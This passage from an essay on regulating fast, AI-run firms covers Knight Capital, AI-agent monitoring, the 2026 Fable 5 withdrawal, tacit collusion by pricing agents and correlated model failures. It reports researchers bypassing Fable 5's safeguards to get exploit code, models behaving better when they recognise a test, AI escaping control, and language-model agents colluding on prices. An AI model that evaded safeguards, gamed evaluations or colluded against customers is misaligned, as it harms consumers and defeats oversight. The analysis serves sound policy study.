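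Knight's staff also had advantages that outsiders usually lack. They could switch the system off without a court order, and they had a strong reason to hurry because their own firm was losing money. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted Knight. Knight's orders also hurt other traders by helping to move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%. But a firm whose harm falls almost entirely on other people may keep making a profit, in which case it won't run out of money and may not want to stop.

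### Why trading halts don't suit most industries

After the Flash Crash, regulators and exchanges added automatic safeguards. In May 2010, the SEC chair told Congress that exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved too sharply. A later system blocks trades outside a band around the recent price. These measures apply to individual stocks, so a faulty firm can keep trading others.

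The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to firms instead. It requires brokers to block erroneous orders before they reach the market and to limit their total exposure. The rule had applied to Knight for a year when the router failed. The penalty came only after the failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. In 2014 the SEC added rules on testing and backup plans for exchanges and other important trading systems.

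Financial markets are unusually easy to pause. Orders pass through a small number of exchanges, prices show within seconds that something is wrong, and exchanges can cancel many bad trades afterwards. A five-minute delay does most investors little harm. By contrast, a chemical leak may not show up in any price, and nobody can undo it. A hospital can't suspend an operation for five minutes because its supplier's software has placed a strange order, and a lender's customers may not learn for months that it has treated them illegally.

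A firm could still build safeguards into its own AI agents. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that watch what agents do and either halt them or call a person. It says the need for monitoring depends on the stakes, whether an action is reversible, and what the agent can do. For example, an agent that drafts advertisements could work with little supervision, while one that transfers money might have to wait for a check before each large payment.

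Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and it can produce too many alarms. If a firm's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, people have 1,000 false alarms to examine each day. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours, or 21 full-time staff. The firm could set the monitor to flag fewer actions, but the monitor would then miss more real failures. A firm under competitive pressure might prefer to do that, so regulators would probably have to set the standard.

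### Fines, managers and the right to operate

Besides stopping harmful firms, the law threatens them with punishment. This threat can work even if no one reacts quickly, as long as whoever makes the firm's decisions cares about being punished.

Fines should still influence an AI manager that tries to maximise profit, and it might weigh them more carefully than a person would. But a fine only works if it is large enough to matter and the firm still has the money to pay it. Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what it had already lost. A fast firm could earn a large profit from an illegal scheme and pay it out to its owners before anyone started investigating.

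Personal liability weakens much more when no manager is a person. An AI chief executive can't go to prison, and a ban from running companies wouldn't end its career. Existing law relies on people. The market access rule, for example, requires a broker's chief executive to certify personally every year that the broker's controls comply with the rule.

This didn't help much at Knight. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that mentioned "processes" for complying with the rule but didn't say that the controls complied. Nobody noticed the drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar one. All of them believed the firm was following the rule. The threat of punishment gives managers a reason to avoid problems they know about, but it can't reveal a faulty server they haven't thought to check.

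The law could hold an owner, a human director or the developer of the AI system responsible for an automated firm's actions. The responsible party couldn't inspect thousands of decisions per second, but might refuse to sign until the firm had reliable monitoring and an emergency stop. This would preserve some deterrence, though less if the firm paid someone with little money and no understanding of the business to take the blame.

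Taking away a firm's right to operate is the sanction that AI management weakens least, because it works even if nobody feels threatened by it. A government can withdraw a firm's licence or order banks and computing suppliers to stop serving it, which would disable the firm whether its chief executive was a person or a program. However, the owners of an automated firm might register another company and start the same software there within minutes. Regulators would then have to ban the software or the owners as well as the company.

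### Companies controlled by software

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might already allow a company with no people in control. Someone would set up a limited liability company (LLC) with an operating agreement that required the company to follow a computer system's decisions. This founder, the only member, would then withdraw, leaving the software in control of a legal entity that could own property, sign contracts and go to court. Critics doubt that courts would accept this, since many LLC laws dissolve a company that has no members.

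In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that companies run by software would be especially suited to crime, because punishment deters people more than it deters software. LoPucki also thought governments would find these companies hard to control. American states usually don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration to another state or country, and places that compete for registration fees have a reason to keep their rules lax.

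Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. But a human director can approve whatever an AI system recommends, and Delaware has no such rule for managers of LLCs.

Recent rules and proposals have done little to settle whether outsiders can stop a fast firm in time. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a requirement to report who ultimately owns or controls them, which makes LoPucki's concern about hidden control more serious. Delaware's proposed company for AI agents would begin as a supervised trial. Argentina's bill would make a person answerable for a company's debts, but that person might be able to pay only a tiny part of what a large automated firm owed.

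### Two models withdrawn in a day

Governments can act much faster when they know which firm to contact. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

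The US Commerce Department responded on 12 June with an export control order that required Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both were disabled by midnight.

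The government had therefore made a company withdraw a globally used product within three days of its release and within hours of sending a letter. Lawfare explains that this type of letter, called an "is informed" letter, lets the Commerce Department require an export licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. The Miami Herald reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." An official later told Congress that other government agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

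Acting this fast left little time to examine the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and every model could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but its account does suggest that Fable 5 added little to the danger from that technique.

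Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 for general use on 1 July. Mythos 5 had returned to some American organisations a few days before.

The department's legal authority was also uncertain. Export law normally applies when technology is transferred to someone else, but customers used these models remotely, on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Export control experts quoted by the Miami Herald questioned whether the law covered this, and an essay published by the Harvard Law Review raised similar doubts. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that a government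 may need to restrict a dangerous model but warns that officials could use this power to punish critics or favour friends. It recommends that Congress authorise temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. These safeguards need not slow the first response if the review comes after the order.

This case is good evidence that a state can quickly stop a firm it can identify, as long as the firm cooperates. Anthropic is an American company with staff, offices and customers that it could lose by disobeying. It could also switch off its models on the computers where they ran. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, other people can run copies that the developer can't recall. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes this loss of control but thinks export controls can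 still work in some places.

The Fable 5 order also concerned a possible misuse that other researchers had already found, so officials didn't have to discover that a firm was secretly doing harm. In DuPont's case, that discovery took decades. Even a government that can switch off a model in an evening may need years to learn that a firm using it has poisoned a river.

### Ten firms or a thousand?

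Regulators would find it easier to understand ten firms than a thousand. Suppose one inspector needs a year to learn how a firm works, and checking the whole economy's output takes another 200 inspector-years. Supervising 1,000 firms would then take 1,200 inspector-years, and supervising ten would take 210. Most of this advantage would disappear if the thousand firms used identical software, since inspectors could learn that software once.

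Having many firms makes some problems easier to spot. If 999 lenders reject about 10% of applicants from a particular town and one rejects 60%, an inspector has an obvious place to start. With ten giants in different industries, the inspector may have no similar firms to compare. Small firms also make smaller mistakes, and regulators can learn from these before a larger firm repeats them. This learning isn't automatic. Knight, for example, lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 after mistakenly trading on test data, but it fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls.

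The number of firms matters most when a regulator has to decide whether to stop one. If one of ten equal firms closes, the other nine must each produce about 11% more to replace its output, compared with about 0.1% more each if one of 1,000 closes. Automated firms might manage an 11% increase quickly if they only needed more computing power, but not if they needed more factories or hospital beds. Officials might therefore hesitate to close a firm that supplied a tenth of the country's food, even if they had strong evidence against it. Such a large firm could also afford better lawyers and more lobbyists, and its managers would know how much the country depended on it.

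A regulator could reduce this problem by making sure each giant can shut down one activity at a time. The Commerce Department's order left Anthropic's other models running, so customers could switch to those or to a rival's. Similarly, a regulator could more easily order a firm to halt one lending program or one chemical process than to close entirely, if the firm had built its systems so that the rest could keep working.

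## Whether a few fast firms act together more easily

A regulator who hesitates to close one of ten giant firms would have even more trouble if the other nine took its side. Rivals do sometimes collude, holding prices up or dividing a market, either by agreement (explicit collusion) or by adjusting to each other without one (tacit collusion). According to economists' standard account, how long collusion lasts depends on how many firms there are and how quickly they react to each other, and automation could change both.

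### When it pays to stay loyal

A cartel member can always make a quick profit by charging slightly less than the others, so the cartel needs a deterrent. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, the deterrent is a price war.

Suppose n firms make the same product at the same cost. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of Π each period and share it equally. A firm that undercuts the others by a cent wins every customer and earns almost all of Π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost and keep them there forever, so nobody makes a profit again.

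The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. If the interest rate per period is r, then δ = 1 / (1 + r). A firm that stays loyal can expect profits worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

while a firm that cheats gets Π once. Loyalty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

or, in terms of the interest rate, n ≤ 1 + 1/r.

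Suppose ten cement companies could earn $100 million a year between them by acting together, the interest rate is 10%, and rivals need a year to react to cheating. Each company that keeps to the agreement earns $10 million a year, which is worth $110 million today. A cheater would take $100 million before the others reacted, so all ten keep to the agreement. The agreement can hold with up to 11 companies, but with 12 each share would be worth only about $92 million, and cheating would be more profitable.

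A period is the time a cheat has before its rivals respond. If they respond within a day, the interest rate per period is 10%/365, or about 0.027%, and the limit rises to 3,651 firms.

| Time rivals take to react | Most firms that can sustain collusion at 10% a year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 |
| 1 month | 121 |
| 1 week | 521 |
| 1 day | 3,651 |
| 1 hour | 87,601 |

Speed can therefore replace fewness. Ten firms could collude even if they took a year to react, and 1,000 firms could do it if they reacted within about three and a half days. On this account, automating 1,000 firms might do as much for collusion as merging them into ten. (AI systems that merged their goals, as Dai suggested, wouldn't need the threat of a price war at all.)

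The same arithmetic applies to other joint policies that each firm would be tempted to abandon. For example, ten food suppliers might agree to boycott a country until it repealed a safety law. Any one of them could break the boycott and sell to the whole country, so the boycott would last only if the others could punish that firm soon enough. Collusion could therefore give firms power over governments as well as over prices.

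### Secret discounts and new rivals

These limits depend on three assumptions, any of which can fail: the firms are alike, they notice cheating at once, and no new firm enters the market.

Cheating is hard to see if a supplier gives one customer a secret discount. A rival that loses sales then can't tell whether someone has cheated or demand has fallen. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that can see only their own prices and sales, in a market where demand disappears with probability μ in each period. The firms have to start a price war after bad luck too, because otherwise every cheat would blame bad luck. Applying the same reasoning to n firms gives the condition

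δ(1 − μ) ≥ 1 − 1/n

If demand disappears on one day in a hundred, the limit on cartel size for firms that react within a day falls from 3,651 members to 97. A very large cartel therefore needs its members to see each other's prices as well as react quickly. Petrol stations display their prices on signs, but firms that negotiate each contract in private don't show theirs to rivals.

A cartel's high prices attract new rivals, which threaten it by leaving less profit to protect. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion can't last without some barrier to entry. Automation could weaken such barriers, since a new AI-run firm might cost almost nothing to set up. But if each firm needed $100 billion worth of computing to compete, as in Patel's example of an AI chief executive, newcomers would be rare. This makes collusion a more serious worry with ten giants than with 1,000 small firms, even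 if they all react equally fast.

Innovation also undermines collusion. A firm that expects to invent something much better than its rivals' products has little to fear from a price war with them. If AI greatly speeds up research, many cartels might break up.

Customers can also protect themselves against collusion. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk so that suppliers compete for larger contracts less often. Losing a contract then costs a supplier more, and the others have to wait longer to punish a supplier that underbid them. This should work against fast firms too, because they still have to wait for the next contract, however quickly their software can change a price. If a contract comes up only once every three years, at most four firms can sustain collusion at a discount rate of 10% a year.

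Even when all the conditions hold, the formula shows only that collusion could last once it had started. To start colluding, the firms still have to settle on a price, and in tacit collusion they have to do so without discussing it.

### People in laboratory markets

Economists test how often people manage this by having them play competing firms for real money. In an experiment published in 2004, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had groups of two to five sellers repeatedly choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rose. Some pairs held back output to keep the price up. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as they would if each seller pursued its own short-term interest. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some came close to perfect competition.

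More experience helps pairs collude, but not larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated an experiment in which people played for 1,200 periods. Their pairs slowly became more collusive, as in the original, but none of their groups of four became permanently collusive. Average output in those groups was always above the level that economists expect without collusion.

In experiments where sellers choose prices, smaller groups also generally collude more. A study titled *24* found less collusion and lower average prices as the number of firms rose from two to four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* mentions, in its literature review, an experiment in which collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. In another experiment, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference wasn't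 statistically significant when the players were managers.

The formula would allow far larger cartels than these. In laboratory experiments, players see the results of every round and lose almost nothing by waiting for the next one, yet groups of four usually fail to collude. Their main difficulty seems to be agreeing on a plan without talking. In a 2012 experiment by Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann, talking raised sellers' profits in groups of every size tested, and raised them most in medium-sized groups.

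The number of firms seems to matter less in real cartels, whose members hold meetings. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2011) examined 81 international cartels and found that neither the number of members nor the interest rate had a significant effect on how long a cartel lasted. Their data include only cartels that the authorities caught, and those that escaped might be different. Still, the two kinds of evidence are consistent if having many firms mainly hinders collusion among firms that can't talk. AI agents can exchange messages very easily, though the messages could later serve as evidence of an illegal agreement.

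### Software that learns to price

Pricing software might get around this difficulty by learning to collude without any messages. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors tested this in a 2020 paper in the *American Economic Review*. They used a simple method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price, given the firms' recent prices. The program sometimes tries a price at random, and it updates the table based on the profit it earns.

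In the main simulation, two such programs sold similar products that cost $1 each to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would have raised each firm's profit by roughly half. The programs captured about 85% of that extra profit, although nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other punished it, as the theory requires, by cutting its own. Both then gradually returned to the high price.

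Adding programs weakened the effect but did not remove it. Groups of three programs earned 64% of the extra profit and groups of four earned 56%, whereas the groups of four people that Huck and his colleagues studied never colluded.

However, the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its software in a simulation, but its real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on controlling collusion among AI agents, notes that the stability of this kind of collusion depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that programs may instead end up at high prices because they stop experimenting too soon. Customers pay the same either way, but a regulator could fix a lack of experimentation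 more easily than a learned strategy of punishing price cuts.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017, but there is no public list of the stations that use it. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu therefore looked for sudden changes in behaviour that suggested a station had started using the software, such as changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster.

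In the 2020 version of the study, margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it and didn't change when only one did.

Better forecasts of demand should have helped stations without competitors too, so the software probably raised margins by weakening competition. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs learning to avoid price wars. The study's main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations had the software. A station's owners might have changed their pricing strategy for some other reason at about the same time. The market also suits collusion unusually well, because German stations must report every price change to a public database. The government meant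 this to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also shows each station what its rivals charge.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because their training already covers a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the design. Each agent set a price, then saw every firm's price and its own sales and profit. The researchers compared prices over the last 50 periods with the competitive price and the monopoly price.

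The researchers also compared two sets of instructions. One emphasised avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, while the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Neither told the agents to collude. Prices were above the competitive level with both, and higher with the first. An owner could therefore raise prices with a harmless-looking sentence about protecting profits, perhaps without realising it.

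GPT-4 is now an old model, but more recent research suggests that the number of sellers still matters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that language-model agents raised prices by 22% when there were two of them and 36% when there were three, but by only 11% with four and 3% with five. These agents gave weight to future profits. Agents that considered only current profits priced competitively, as the theory predicts.

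Prices therefore came close to the competitive level at about the group size where people stop colluding. None of these experiments had close to 1,000 sellers, so the formula's prediction for very large groups of fast firms remains untested.

Mixing different kinds of software can also prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a language model and a Q-learning program couldn't keep prices high. The language model tried to establish a cooperative pattern, but the Q-learning program couldn't interpret it, and both moved toward competitive prices. So ten firms with very different pricing systems might compete harder than 100 firms that all used the same one. But language models from different developers can understand each other's messages. In Vending-Bench, they agreed on prices, though they often broke the agreements.

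Firms can also avoid competition by selling different things. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models could choose which of several products to sell. They divided the market, each concentrating on some of the products, even though they couldn't communicate directly.

The same paper cites 2026 research on AI shopping assistants, in which online platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the assistants' biases. Consumers lost out even though nobody had made an agreement. This weakens Hanson's argument that customers will be safe because they will have AI advisers too, because an adviser is much less useful if sellers have learned how to mislead it.

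### What competition law can reach

American law forbids agreements to restrain trade, but it doesn't forbid high prices. Two firms that watch each other's public prices and independently decide not to undercut them are usually within the law. If fast software made this tacit collusion common, customers would pay more and the authorities might be unable to prosecute anyone.

Recent cases have mostly involved many firms that share one supplier of pricing software. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued several Las Vegas hotels for using Cendyn's software. Each hotel had licensed the software separately, and the guests didn't claim that it passed confidential information between hotels. In November 2025, RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, agreed to settle a US Justice Department case. Under the settlement, its software may not use competitors'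 private data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into following the algorithm's recommendations.

These measures would make it harder for 1,000 landlords to coordinate rents through one company's software instead of meeting. They would do little about two separate AI managers that had learned from public prices not to undercut each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that nobody can verify how human executives reason about prices either, so the authorities judge their conduct. An AI manager's conduct could be easier to investigate, because an official could put a copy of it in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see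 whether it starts a price war. However, a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

### Agreements to be careful

Coordination can also make firms safer. The boards in Critch's example would have watched their AI chief executives more closely if they could all have agreed to do so, and ten boards would reach such an agreement more easily than 1,000.

The companies that develop AI have a similar problem. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could move faster than people can understand or control. It says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

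In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI improves, and their governments would try to reach a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if developers spent them on alignment.

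An agreement to slow down is like a cartel in that each member would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it. Having few members should therefore help, and so should evaluators who can spot a violation within days. But violations are harder to punish than in a cartel. Cement companies can respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. If one AI company secretly trained a far more capable model, the others could resume their own training but might never catch up. As Ivaldi and colleagues' point about innovation implies, the threat of retaliation does little to deter a firm that expects to leave its rivals behind. So the same ten firms might fix prices for years but fail to keep a safety agreement.

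Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to delay new products give their customers less choice, whatever their reason. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026), four paying users of AI products sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow down.

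Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver (an official exemption from competition law), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Companies can publicly support a slowdown without having agreed to one, so these statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement. But the suit may make executives more cautious about even discussing safety with their rivals.

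The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad legal exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (an attempt by established companies to keep out new ones), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports a more modest proposal, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats.

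Antitrust experts are also wary of a special exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them about safety cooperation, and almost none wanted Congress to create an exemption. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), they most often thought that existing law could handle such cooperation but that official guidance would help. A company could, for instance, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan.

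One of the experts noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court rejected this defence.

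A third expert preferred direct regulation of AI development, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they don't put safety first. Regulation also doesn't require the firms to agree on anything. It would matter less whether there were ten firms or 1,000, since a law can bind them all.

### Six weeks alone

A company can slow down on its own without anyone's permission. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

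The likely effect on dangerous AI is much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

One reason is that Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research, so rivals' continued work doesn't fully explain the estimate. A different kind of delay might achieve more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows the AI Futures Project's median estimates, which are very uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods assume that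 the waits would apply throughout the group's expected period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even the 60-day wait would therefore gain much less than the one or two years Amodei hopes for.

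These forecasts leave out one possible benefit of acting alone, that other companies may follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei says companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. Amodei has a stake in this claim, since it helps justify Anthropic's decision to build advanced AI. Even if no other company waited, the delay could also be worthwhile if it made the next model safer.

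Lifland doubts that voluntary steps or even American laws would be enough. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe would probably require slowing down for many years, and that the United States leads China by much less than that. A few American companies might keep an agreement with each other, but they would lose their lead if they slowed down for that long and Chinese companies didn't.

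## Whether many firms fail separately or together

Firms can do harm at the same time without coordinating if they all depend on the same faulty part. Whether they share such a part can matter more than how many firms there are.

### The same average harm

Suppose each of 1,000 small firms has a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that does 1 unit of harm, such as a chemical leak that poisons one village. Each of ten large firms has the same chance of failing, but it is 100 times as big and does 100 units of harm. The expected harm per year is

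1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1 unit with many firms

10 × 0.001 × 100 = 1 unit with few firms

If firms fail independently, one firm's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. The chance that at least one of n firms fails in a given year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 firms and 1% for ten.

The economy with many firms therefore has a leak in most years but hardly ever has a terrible year. It would have five or more leaks about once in 275 years, and ten or more about once in nine million. The chance of 100 leaks in one year is less than 1 in 10^160. With ten firms, a leak happens on average in only one year in 100, but it is a catastrophe of 100 units. The chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century is 63%.

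An insurer with unlimited money could charge both economies the same premium. But the people living in them would probably find a hundred small leaks spread over a century easier to bear than one huge leak, because neighbouring villages can take people in after a small leak.

The calculation assumes that a large firm fails as a whole. If a large firm has 100 plants that can only fail separately, it behaves like 100 small firms. Automation makes a difference here because one AI system running all the plants could make the same mistake in every one of them at once, while the many plant managers in a human-run firm may make different mistakes.

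### One flaw in every firm

Now suppose that all the firms run on the same base model, and that the only danger is a flaw in it that has a 0.1% chance each year of making every firm fail. Both economies then have the same 0.1% yearly chance of losing 1,000 units.

| Economy | Chance of any failure in a year | Chance of at least 100 units of harm | Chance of 1,000 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
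| 1,000 firms, independent failures | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 firms, independent failures | 1% | 1% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 firms, one shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 firms, one shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Expected harm is still 1 unit a year in every row. The shared flaw makes failures rarer but much larger, and having many firms no longer gives any protection.

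Real firms would fail partly for their own reasons and partly for shared ones. Reliability engineers describe this with a "beta factor", β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In this example, the yearly chance of losing 1,000 units is

β × 0.1%

If β is 10%, this comes to 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years, which is vastly more likely than 1,000 independent failures in the same year. If society could recover from 100 units of harm but not from 1,000, nearly all the risk of permanent disaster in both economies would come from the shared flaw.

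Using several base models reduces the harm a single flaw can do. If the 1,000 firms divide equally among three models, each with its own 0.1% chance of a flaw, the chance that some model fails rises to 0.3% a year, but each failure does only 333 units of harm. The risk of a large disaster is then like that of an economy with three firms that fail separately.

A shared model might also be safer than the systems it replaces, because its developer can afford to test it thoroughly and can correct a fault for everyone at once. If the chance of a flaw were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, expected harm would fall from 1 unit a year to 0.1. The small leaks would disappear, but the 1,000-unit disaster would still be possible.

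### When one small firm is enough

So far, small firms have done only small harm, but some technologies could let a small firm do much more. A biotechnology company with 20 employees could release a pathogen that spreads around the world, and a small software company might run an AI system that escapes its control and copies itself elsewhere.

Suppose each firm, whatever its size, independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. With 1,000 firms, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. With ten firms, it is 0.001% a year, or 0.1% over a century. In this case, having many firms is about a hundred times as dangerous, and one careless firm can cause a catastrophe however careful the other 999 are.

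The argument that fewer firms are safer assumes that the danger comes from each firm rather than each experiment. If a giant ran 100 laboratories, each as risky as a small firm's only laboratory, ten giants would be as dangerous as 1,000 small firms. Having fewer firms helps only if a giant supervises its laboratories better than separate owners would.

Shared software has the opposite effect here from its effect on the leaks. If all 1,000 firms relied on one model to refuse dangerous experiments, and a flaw in that model were the only way for things to go wrong, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The flaw would affect every firm, but that wouldn't matter because a failure at one firm is enough to cause a catastrophe. A regulator might therefore want firms to use different models for lending money but the same well-tested safeguard for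 ordering DNA.

### Two employers and one algorithm

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

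In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next candidate on a list that may have been wrong about the top one, whereas if both use human evaluators, the second firm chooses from a separate ranking.

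In this example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, is as follows.

| | Rival uses a person | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a person | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

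A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 6.18 each, although they would have got 6.21 each if both had kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is an algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off.

The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and an algorithm much better than the human evaluators would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Sharing an algorithm may therefore do only modest harm in normal times, but that result doesn't cover a sudden change that makes the algorithm wrong for everyone.

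### Different models, same wrong answers

Firms might avoid sharing flaws if they bought their AI from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

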